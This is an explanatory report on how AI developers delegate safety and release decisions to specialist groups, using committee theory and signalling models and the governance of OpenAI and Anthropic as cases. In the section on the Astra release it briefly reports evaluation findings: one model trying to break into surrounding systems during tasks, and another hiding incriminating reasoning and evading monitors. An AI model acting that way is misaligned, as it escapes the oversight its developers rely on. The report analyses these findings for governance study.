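# Delegating AI safety decisions to specialist subgroups

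## What does it mean to delegate an AI safety decision to a subgroup?

An AI company delegates a safety decision when its board or executives hand part of the judgement to a smaller group of specialists. The specialists may study a question and report back, or they may decide it themselves. Companies delegate because their leaders cannot read every test result, and many could not interpret the results if they did. Legislatures similarly leave much of their work to committees, and political scientists have studied this arrangement for more than a century. Their theories of committee power can help us think about who really decides whether an AI system is safe enough.

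In this report, the delegating body is the board, executive or assembly that holds the formal right to decide. The subgroup is the smaller specialist body that works on the question for the delegating body.

### One release decision

Before a chief executive can decide whether to release a new AI model, other people have chosen the tests, read the results, judged the safeguards and written the recommendation. This work can be hard to see from outside. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause, so from outside it looks like one person's decision.

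Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. For models that do not push the frontier, its staff may skip expensive methods such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Skipping a trial is a safety judgement that staff make before the evidence exists. Someone also has to set the thresholds for concern. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If the threshold had been 0.85, only one of those scores would have counted. The choice probably mattered little in this case, since Anthropic already treated its recent models as able to help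 a person with basic training make a known weapon.

Interpreting the results takes even more judgement. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two put it level with a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. On a separate test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are sensible, but an executive who reads "inconclusive" is relying on a specialist's interpretation of the result.

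When Anthropic's staff conclude that the safeguards already keep a risk low, they may spend less time determining whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic described a process in which subject experts document their findings and colleagues comment on them. A Responsible Scaling Officer then receives the material and makes the final decision about risk. The company acknowledged that its view of what models can do rests more and more on subjective judgement, because Mythos Preview had outgrown many of the objectively scored tests. The officer can check a score against a threshold, but it is much harder to check an expert's impression without going back to the expert.

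The same case also suggests that specialists can influence decisions outside the official channel. The formal assessment of Mythos Preview concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to a small number of partners for cyber defence. The company said its scaling policy had not required this. It acted on a different set of specialist findings, which showed that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during testing.

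A chief executive who gets a safety warning just before a release can act on it or not, but has little time to commission a second opinion. Bloomberg Businessweek described a message that reached Amodei days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior members of the safety team were worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons.

Economists distinguish between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information, and that person or group may not have formal authority.

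### Strictness on a scale from 0 to 10

A company rarely decides only whether to release a model, because it can also choose the safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, one for the general public and one for vetted users. Safeguard strictness can be put on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means release with no safeguards and 10 means safeguards so strict that only the company can use the model. A single scale leaves out differences such as who gets access, which requests a filter blocks, and how closely staff monitor use, but it is enough to define the terms.

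An actor's ideal point is the outcome it likes best. If the board's is 4 and the evaluation team's is 7, the preference gap between them is 3. The default is what happens if nobody adopts a proposal. In this example it is 2, because the previous model's safeguards would carry over.

Under an open rule, the delegating body may change a proposal freely. Under a closed rule, it may only accept the proposal or keep the default. Suppose the evaluation team proposes 5, the board's ideal point is 4, and the default is 2. Under an open rule, the board amends the proposal to 4. Under a closed rule, it has to choose between 5 and 2. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, measure an actor's loss as the square of the distance from the actor's ideal point. On that measure, the board loses (5 − 4)² = 1 under the proposal and (2 − 4)² = 4 under the default,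 so it accepts 5 even though it would prefer 4.

All this assumes that the board knows what its choice will lead to, and usually it does not. Gilligan and Krehbiel therefore separate a policy from its outcome. In their model, the outcome equals the policy plus a random amount, which a committee can learn only by spending resources on study. For example, a board may vote for safeguards of strictness 4, but if determined users get around half of them, the strictness in practice is 2. The evaluation team may have known beforehand that this would happen.

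### Why a majority defers to its committees

Shortly before he became Speaker of the United States House of Representatives, Thomas Brackett Reed described the knowledge held in its committees by calling the typical committee "the eye, the ear, the hand, and very often the brain of the House". Woodrow Wilson, a young scholar in 1885 and later president, called committees "dim dungeons of silence" because they could keep a bill from reaching a vote.

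Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, quote both men and then ask why the arrangement lasts. Nothing forces a majority to accept it. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee that refuses to report it. They seldom do, and when they have, the bill has almost never become law. Members even appear to vote down amendments that a clear majority supports, out of deference to the committee. Gilligan and Krehbiel found the same oddity in closed rules of debate, which limit what the majority can do to a committee's bill even though the majority itself approves them.

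One answer is the informational theory, which holds that committees exist to gather expertise that the whole body can use. Studying an issue takes time and effort, and the body spends less of both if a few members do it for everyone. But a committee with its own preferences may slant its reports. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's account, the majority suspects this and amends or rejects the committee's proposals. The committee sees that its work changes little and stops doing it, so the majority decides without the expertise it needed. Deferring to the committee can prevent this, since a committee that expects to have influence has a reason to learn. Krehbiel developed the argument at book length in *Information and Legislative Organization*, against the common view that Congress is organised mainly for trading favours. The experiments in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018)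 give the basic premise some laboratory support. Players in the role of committee members improved the legislature's decisions even when their interests differed from its own.

The distributive theory starts from those favours and holds that committees exist to give members special influence over the matters they value most. *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall, 1988) gives the example of one group of legislators who want dams and bridges and another who want a regulatory agency that benefits their constituents. The groups agree to vote for each other's bills, but once the dams are built, the first group could join a new majority and abolish the agency's benefits. A committee system prevents this if the second group controls the committee in charge of the regulation, because no repeal can then reach a vote without its consent. Each group gives up influence over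 the other's subject in return for control over its own, and members from farm districts seek seats on the agriculture committee. The majority defers on any one subject because every member expects the same deference on another. Shepsle and Weingast doubt that mutual courtesy alone could sustain such a bargain, and suggest that committees enforce it through their chance to kill a bill after the full chamber has amended it.

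The evidence does not settle whether the informational or the distributive theory is right. Gaines, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Study of Legislative Committees* that dozens of publications have not resolved even whether committees want something different from what their chamber wants. They add that the theories are distinct but not wholly incompatible, and that a further family of theories centres on political parties. If the informational theory is closer to the truth, the danger for an AI developer is that its board interferes so much that its experts stop investigating. If the distributive theory is closer, the danger is that departments each control their own area and do not challenge one another's decisions.

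### Security, compliance, and research and evaluation

Neither theory was written with AI companies in mind, so what follows applies them by analogy. Three kinds of subgroup matter most for safety decisions at an AI developer.

A security group protects the company's systems and above all the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Its staff know which attacks the defences would stop, who has access to what, and what nearly went wrong last month. They tend to want fewer people with access and more time, and they will take more blame for a stolen model than for a late one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation for delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment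 (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Leadership accepted the delay in this case, but a security team cannot count on that every time.

A compliance group knows which law applies and what it requires, which can depend on how a term is defined. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. In the framework it keeps for regulators, the term covers large-scale harm that includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. An executive who hears that catastrophic risk is "low" needs to know which meaning the speaker intends. Compliance staff mainly want a record that will satisfy a regulator, which doesn't necessarily make them strict. If the executives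 want more safety than the law requires, the compliance group may be content with the legal minimum, and it may favour a safeguard that is easy to document over one that does more good.

Research and evaluation staff know how the model behaves and how hard they tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic reported that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. Hardly anyone outside the testing teams could have spotted them. Research and evaluation staff also often seem to want more caution than a commercial timetable allows. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who see a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Anthropic's pause came six days later, so the staff's worry doesn't prove that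 their leaders want something different. Researchers can also favor less caution, since a team that has spent a year building a safeguard has some reason to hope that everyone finds it good enough.

### How far the comparison with a legislature holds

The biggest problem with the comparison is that a company is a hierarchy. In the system that Weingast and Marshall describe, a committee seat is close to property because members can keep it for as long as they like, provided voters re-elect them, and seniority determines who leads. The head of an evaluation team has no such security, since executives appoint the team and can dismiss its members, merge it with another team or send the next question elsewhere.

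The distributive theory is the hardest to apply to a company, because it relies on re-election and on bargains between equals who cannot otherwise hold each other to their word. Weingast and Marshall drew on the economics of the firm to build it, but they stress that a firm's solutions to broken promises do not carry over directly to a legislature, and there is no reason to expect the transfer to be easier in the other direction. Specialists in a company have no voters to please, and it is not obvious that careers, professional standards and convictions bind them together as tightly as a farm district binds its representative. The puzzle also changes, from why a majority in Congress limits its own power to why a boss who could overrule the experts at any time so often approves what they propose.

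Executives who fire specialists do not gain their knowledge by doing so. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the full legislative chamber can see whether a committee has studied a question but not what it learned, and an executive is in much the same position with an evaluation team. A hierarchy does not remove differences in aims either. Executives can hire people who share their views, but a security chief who answers for thefts will still weigh a launch date differently from a chief executive who answers for revenue.

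The order of events also carries over, with one group drafting and another deciding. An executive may rewrite a recommendation, which is formally an open rule. But suppose the recommendation arrives the evening before launch and proposes safeguards of strictness 5, the only worked-out alternative is to keep the old ones at 2, and nobody has tested anything in between. The executive then has little practical choice but to pick 5 or 2, which is very close to a closed rule.

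## Who decides on safety inside the leading AI developers today?

Five questions help establish who controls a release: who proposes it, who may amend the proposal, who decides, who can stop the decision, and what happens if nobody acts. The answers can change from one stage of a decision to the next. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the main case here because it has published its procedure and signed an agreement about it with a state attorney general. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is included for comparison. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own arrangements, which cannot be inferred from OpenAI's.

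### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

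The subgroup in this procedure is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The delegating body is "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

The first step is to decide whether the procedure applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes to an existing model, such as releasing its weights. It usually excludes smaller models derived from one that OpenAI has already placed below the High threshold. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, which matters because a model outside the framework goes through none of the later steps.

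For a covered model, staff run automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI has set in advance, then send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers. The decision depends on more than test scores, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" about how far to trust them. The group also influences the decision earlier by approving the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. Each threshold corresponds to one of these models.

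If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This is reasonable, but it also gives the group a reason to propose measures that leadership will find easy to accept.

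Leadership then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. It has much more freedom than one OpenAI summary suggests. The summary says leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, which sounds like a closed rule, under which leadership could not amend them. According to the appendix on decision-making, however, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster", the US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate.

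The difference matters if the group is stricter than the chief executive. Suppose the group recommends safeguards of strictness 7, the chief executive's ideal point is 5, and the default is the previous model's safeguards at 2. Under a closed rule, the chief executive would accept 7, because they would lose (7 − 5)² = 4 by accepting and (2 − 5)² = 9 by refusing. Under OpenAI's actual rules, the chief executive can choose 5.

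Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve for one year unless leadership reappoints them, so a member who displeases the chief executive may not be kept on. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so leadership can change the group's advice by replacing the chair.

The group has no veto, but some measures make it harder to ignore. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The group may also seek an opinion from independent experts. A chief executive who overrules the group might therefore have to explain the choice to well-informed staff, which could be quite a strong deterrent in a company where many researchers could find another job within a week.

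OpenAI's rule is that a model at the High threshold stays unreleased until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If leadership never decides, the model stays inside the company. If the advisory group never reports, leadership can proceed without it, so the group cannot hold up the decision by delaying its report.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, conclude that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. It does not specify who makes this judgement. The decision probably goes through the same process, with the advisory group assessing the competitor and leadership deciding how far to relax the safeguards.

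### The board committee's power to stop a release

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions. Fortune (2025) described the central promise as putting safety and security ahead of financial considerations.

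The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee part of the foundation's board, not the corporation's. A contract between the foundation and the corporation must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

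The agreement also requires the corporation's board to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when it decides on safety and security. The board may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This is meant to close the preference gap between the people who run the business and the people who check it, though an outsider would probably struggle to tell why a director made a particular decision.

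The committee could already stop a release before the 2025 agreement. When Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with security concerns. Under the agreement, OpenAI must now notify the California Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, and disputes about the agreement go to a San Francisco court. The Attorney General can't veto such a change and has no say in individual releases.

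A second set of conditions concerns who sits on which board. Kolter is a director of the foundation and not of the corporation, but he may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors, including the committee's chair, had to be on the foundation's board alone within a year. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. He believes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

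According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the corporation's board. The other nine help direct the company that they oversee as foundation directors. OpenAI must train them annually on their duties to each board. The training may help a little, but they will still hear the commercial case for a release in one meeting and have to put it aside in the next.

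The committee's members are also part-time. Under the agreement, the corporation must supply the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Such staff may still exist, but if they don't, the committee has to rely heavily on the people whose decisions it is meant to review.

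Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested model delays on two occasions, so its authority is not only theoretical. It is less clear what "effective approval right" means in practice. It could mean that every major release needs the committee's consent, so a model stays inside the company until the committee acts, or only that the committee can object, so a release goes ahead unless it does. A busy committee would have much more power under the first reading. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could settle this by publishing the contract language. It also wants to know how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", since the committee has no authority over decisions outside those terms.

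The Preparedness Framework gives the committee less power than the later agreement does. Under the framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and require reports, but only the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI wrote the framework six months before the restructuring, when it did not yet have two boards to distinguish. The later agreement is the better guide to the committee's powers, so an employee who reads only the framework would underestimate them.

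### Two frameworks, and the one that has legal force

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

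OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers more kinds of harm than its older Preparedness Framework, and smaller ones, so Not For Private Gain is only partly right to call it a watered-down version. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has not finished setting risk tiers for it.

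The campaign has a stronger case about decisions. Under the older Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group approves threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses the safeguards. Under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, the group's recommendations only inform the written justification for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate". The newer framework also does not include the older one's requirement that OpenAI halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models in use inside the company.

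The two documents differ less on outside testing than the campaign suggests, because both leave the choice to OpenAI. OpenAI "may" seek outside input under the newer one. Under the older one, it "will" work with third parties, but only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

These differences matter because, as Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework. The fuller account of who decides is in the older Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to that document's appendix for "additional detail" on release decisions, but it is unclear whether this reference makes the appendix binding.

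OpenAI also revises the two documents through different processes. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to leadership. More people may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, including the advisory group, the general counsel, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, executives, and the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness. (According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.) OpenAI's legal department runs the process for this framework and decides which updates it needs. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

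Lawyers manage the Frontier Governance Framework, which is legally enforceable, while safety specialists advise on text that probably isn't. Lawyers are the natural people to interpret a statute, but they also have a good reason to promise no more than it requires, because a regulator could punish the company for breaking any additional promise in the framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force, although OpenAI has added important practices around it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework to bring together its new safeguards for training and release. Two weeks later, it was still assessing a model against the April 2025 thresholds. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework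 to codify its newer practices for training runs.

### What happened with Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of this procedure under pressure, because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent.

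By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards on its Astra model were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

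Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have judged Astra's capability and safeguards, leadership should have decided, and the board's committee should have been able to intervene. But OpenAI's posts about Astra attribute the decisions to "we" and name none of these bodies. Although OpenAI may well have followed the procedure exactly, a reader of the posts can't tell whether the advisory group recommended the release, asked for a longer delay, or was divided.

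This matters because the decision involved a trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI responded that these findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a decent argument, but someone had to decide that it was good enough to accept the risk, and under the framework that is leadership's job.

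The framework also lacked the standard that Astra had to meet. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it developed the new requirements.

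Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for improvising these measures when it needed them. In OpenAI's defence, detailed safeguards are difficult to write for a capability that no model yet has, and the company did accept costly delays. The stronger objection concerns authority. A board can check the specialists' conclusion against a standard written in advance, but it has much less to check against if the standard and the conclusion arrive together, whoever wrote them.

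OpenAI did state one new rule clearly. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they do not need the chief executive's approval. This makes sense, since a capable model could do a lot of damage while staff tried to reach an executive. OpenAI does not specify who may restart the work, and that decision could prove more contested.

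### What the law asks about responsibility

Developers can voluntarily sign the European code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk, a task for the board or one of its committees. Ownership means managing the risks, and falls to executives and the managers below them. Support and monitoring means helping those managers and watching their work. Assurance means checking for the board whether the arrangements are adequate, and may involve internal auditors or outsiders.

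This partly addresses the problem in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, where the parent body cannot see what its committee has learned. A board that hears about a risk only from the managers responsible for it is relying on people with an interest in the answer. Assurance is meant to give the board a second source, but it works only if the people who provide it can understand the tests and do not depend on those managers for their careers.

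SB 53 requires less structure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which must include the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its own processes. The developer chooses those practices, so it can give the final decision to a board committee, a risk officer or the chief executive.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI answers these requirements mostly by naming companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees risk for EU purposes. The framework mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews and outside security audits, but it doesn't name a person or body responsible for assurance over release decisions. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the Irish board could keep a model out of Europe after leadership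 and the foundation's committee had approved it.

### Advice, closed rule or full delegation?

The table gives the answers for OpenAI, combining its two frameworks, the 2025 agreement and the rule on alerts from August 2026. "Leadership" means the chief executive or the person designated, and "committee" means the Safety and Security Committee.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who may amend | Who decides | Who can stop it | If nobody acts |
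|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model at High or Critical | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Leadership | Committee or board | No release |
| Review of leadership's decision | Leadership | Committee, by requiring more safeguards | Committee | Committee | Depends on an unpublished contract |
| Pause after a serious alert | Monitoring system | Not specified | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified | Teams should pause if still unsure after 30 minutes; no rule if they fail to respond |
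| Change to the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Leadership | Leadership | Board | Existing text stays |
| Change to the Frontier Governance Framework | Advisory group, executives or named officers | Legal department | Legal department determines what is needed; final approval not specified | Not specified | Existing text stays |

The Safety Advisory Group advises leadership under an open rule. The arrangement is looser than the open rule in the legislative models, because leadership can do without the advice and replace the advisers. Any real authority the group has must come from its knowledge and from the embarrassment of overruling it.

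The group has close to full delegated authority over two preliminary matters, approving the threat models and deciding whether an unclear case falls under the framework. Leadership has a general power to act without the group, so it could presumably intervene in either, but it would first have to notice something to dispute.

The board committee's position is harder to classify. It can demand stricter safeguards or stop a release, but the agreement with the California Attorney General does not mention any power to loosen what leadership proposes. If leadership proposes strictness 5, a committee whose ideal point is 7 can insist on 7, but one whose ideal point is 3 must accept 5 unless the board itself steps in. This is an open rule for amendments towards caution and something like a closed rule for the rest. It suits a body whose purpose is to prevent a reckless release, and leadership's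 choice stands if the committee has no objections.

The same committee is also a subgroup within the foundation, whose board has delegated to it the power to halt a release. On paper, that is close to full delegation. The rule on alerts also comes close, but it covers only a pause in one activity, not what happens to a model.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about risk, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend one. Anthropic delegated the risk judgement almost fully, but that judgement did not determine whether the model would be released. An officer who makes the final decision about risk can still have only some input into what the company does with the model.

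Several gaps in OpenAI's rules could determine the outcome of a close case. The company does not specify who sets the warning levels in its automated tests, or whether the board learns of disagreements within the advisory group that the chair resolves. The Preparedness Framework lets "the Board" reverse a decision, but there are now two boards with nine directors in common, and OpenAI has not updated the text to specify which one.

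## When will a subgroup's advice be informative?

OpenAI's leadership can amend or ignore what its Safety Advisory Group recommends, so the group has influence mainly when leadership believes it. Leadership may doubt the advice because the group might have different aims and slant it, or because the group might not have investigated the question properly. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model of a legislative committee covers both problems. Under the open rule, which lets the legislature amend the committee's proposals, specialists whose aims differ even slightly from the legislature's cannot credibly pass on everything they know, and they often investigate less than would be worthwhile for the two sides together.

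### A board, an evaluation team and an unknown

The model has two players, a committee and the majority of the full chamber. To apply it to an AI developer, let an evaluation team stand in for the committee and a board for the chamber. The board has to decide how strict the safeguards on a new AI system should be. The outcome follows a simple equation:

x = p + w

Suppose w, which the board doesn't know, is how harmless the AI system is, from 0 for the most dangerous system the board considers possible to 1 for the most harmless. The board considers every value in between equally likely. The policy, p, is how far the board relaxes its strictest safeguards, written as a negative number, so 0 keeps them all and −1 drops them all. The outcome, x, is how much protection the public ends up with, compared with the amount the board wants. If w is 0.6, the board would like to set p at −0.6, which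 gives an outcome of 0.

The board's ideal point is therefore 0. The team's is c, which is greater than 0, so the team wants somewhat more protection than the board. As before, losses are squared distances from the ideal point, so the board loses x² and the team loses (x − c)². The team can learn w exactly, but doing so adds k to its loss.

First, the team decides whether to pay k. The board can see whether it did. If the team paid, it learns w and the board does not. The team then makes a recommendation, the board draws what conclusions it can about w, and the board chooses any policy it likes. (In the full model, the board begins by choosing between an open and a closed rule. Here it keeps the open rule.)

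If the team doesn't investigate, its recommendation contains no information and the board ignores it. The board's best guess is that w is 0.5, so it sets p at −0.5. Its expected loss is then the variance of w, which is 1/12 (about 0.083). Advice is useful to the board only if it reduces the expected loss below this level.

### Why the team can't just tell the truth

Suppose that c is 0.1 and the team learns that w is 0.6. If the team reports 0.6 and the board believes it, the board sets p at −0.6 and the outcome is 0, which is 0.1 less protection than the team wants. If the team reports 0.5 instead, the board sets p at −0.5 and the outcome is 0.1, the team's ideal point. A team that the board trusts completely will therefore always make the AI system sound a little more dangerous than it is.

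The board knows what the team wants, so it can work out that the team will understate w by 0.1. It could then add 0.1 to every report. But then the team would do best to understate w by 0.2, and the board would have to add 0.2. Each correction gives the team a reason to understate w by another 0.1, so the board can never rely on a report to give the exact value of w.

On average, the team gains nothing by exaggerating. The board picks the policy that it expects to produce an outcome of 0, whatever the team tells it, so exaggeration can't move the average outcome towards c. If the team could commit to honesty in advance, its expected loss (leaving out k) would be only c², or 0.01. Without that commitment, it loses about four times as much, as the calculation below shows. The team would gladly promise honesty before running its tests, but it would want to break the promise once it had the results.

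### Two categories, split at 0.7

Some information can still get through if the reports are vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with different preferences. They showed that the sender divides the possibilities into categories and, in effect, reports only which category the truth falls into. Gilligan and Krehbiel based the open-rule part of their model on this result. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem itself was right.)

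When c is 0.1, the team can use two categories. It reports "dangerous" if w is below 0.7 and "harmless" if w is above 0.7. The board responds to "dangerous" by assuming that w is 0.35, the middle of that range, and setting p at −0.35. It responds to "harmless" by assuming that w is 0.85 and setting p at −0.85.

This can last only if the team has no reason to lie about the category. The hardest case is a system at the split, where w is 0.7. Reporting "dangerous" gives an outcome of −0.35 + 0.7 = 0.35, and reporting "harmless" gives −0.85 + 0.7 = −0.15. Both outcomes are 0.25 away from the team's ideal point of 0.1, so the team is indifferent. If w is 0.6, "dangerous" leaves the team 0.15 from its ideal point and "harmless" leaves it 0.35 away, so it truthfully reports "dangerous". If w is 0.8, those distances are reversed and it truthfully reports "harmless".

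A split at 0.5 would not last, though it might seem more natural. The board would set p at −0.25 or −0.75, and the team would then prefer to report "dangerous" for any w up to 0.6. Once the board realised this and adjusted its policies, the team would extend the category to 0.65, then 0.675, and so on until it reached 0.7.

When w is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, the average squared error from guessing the middle is the square of the range's width divided by 12. The "dangerous" category is 0.7 wide and comes up 70% of the time, and the "harmless" category is 0.3 wide and comes up 30% of the time. The board's expected loss is therefore 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no information and zero if it knew w.

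By the same reasoning, each category must in general be wider than its neighbour on the harmless side by four times the preference gap. With a gap of 0.1, the two categories are 0.3 and 0.7 wide, a difference of 0.4. A third category would not fit, because the widths would be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. With a gap of 0.25, a second category would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, so there is only one category and the team's reports convey no information. The table shows how quickly the advice gets worse as the gap grows. The last column is explained below.

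| Preference gap (c) | Categories | Splits | Board's expected loss | Most the team would pay to learn w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact reports | None needed | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.0674 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.031 | 0.0525 |
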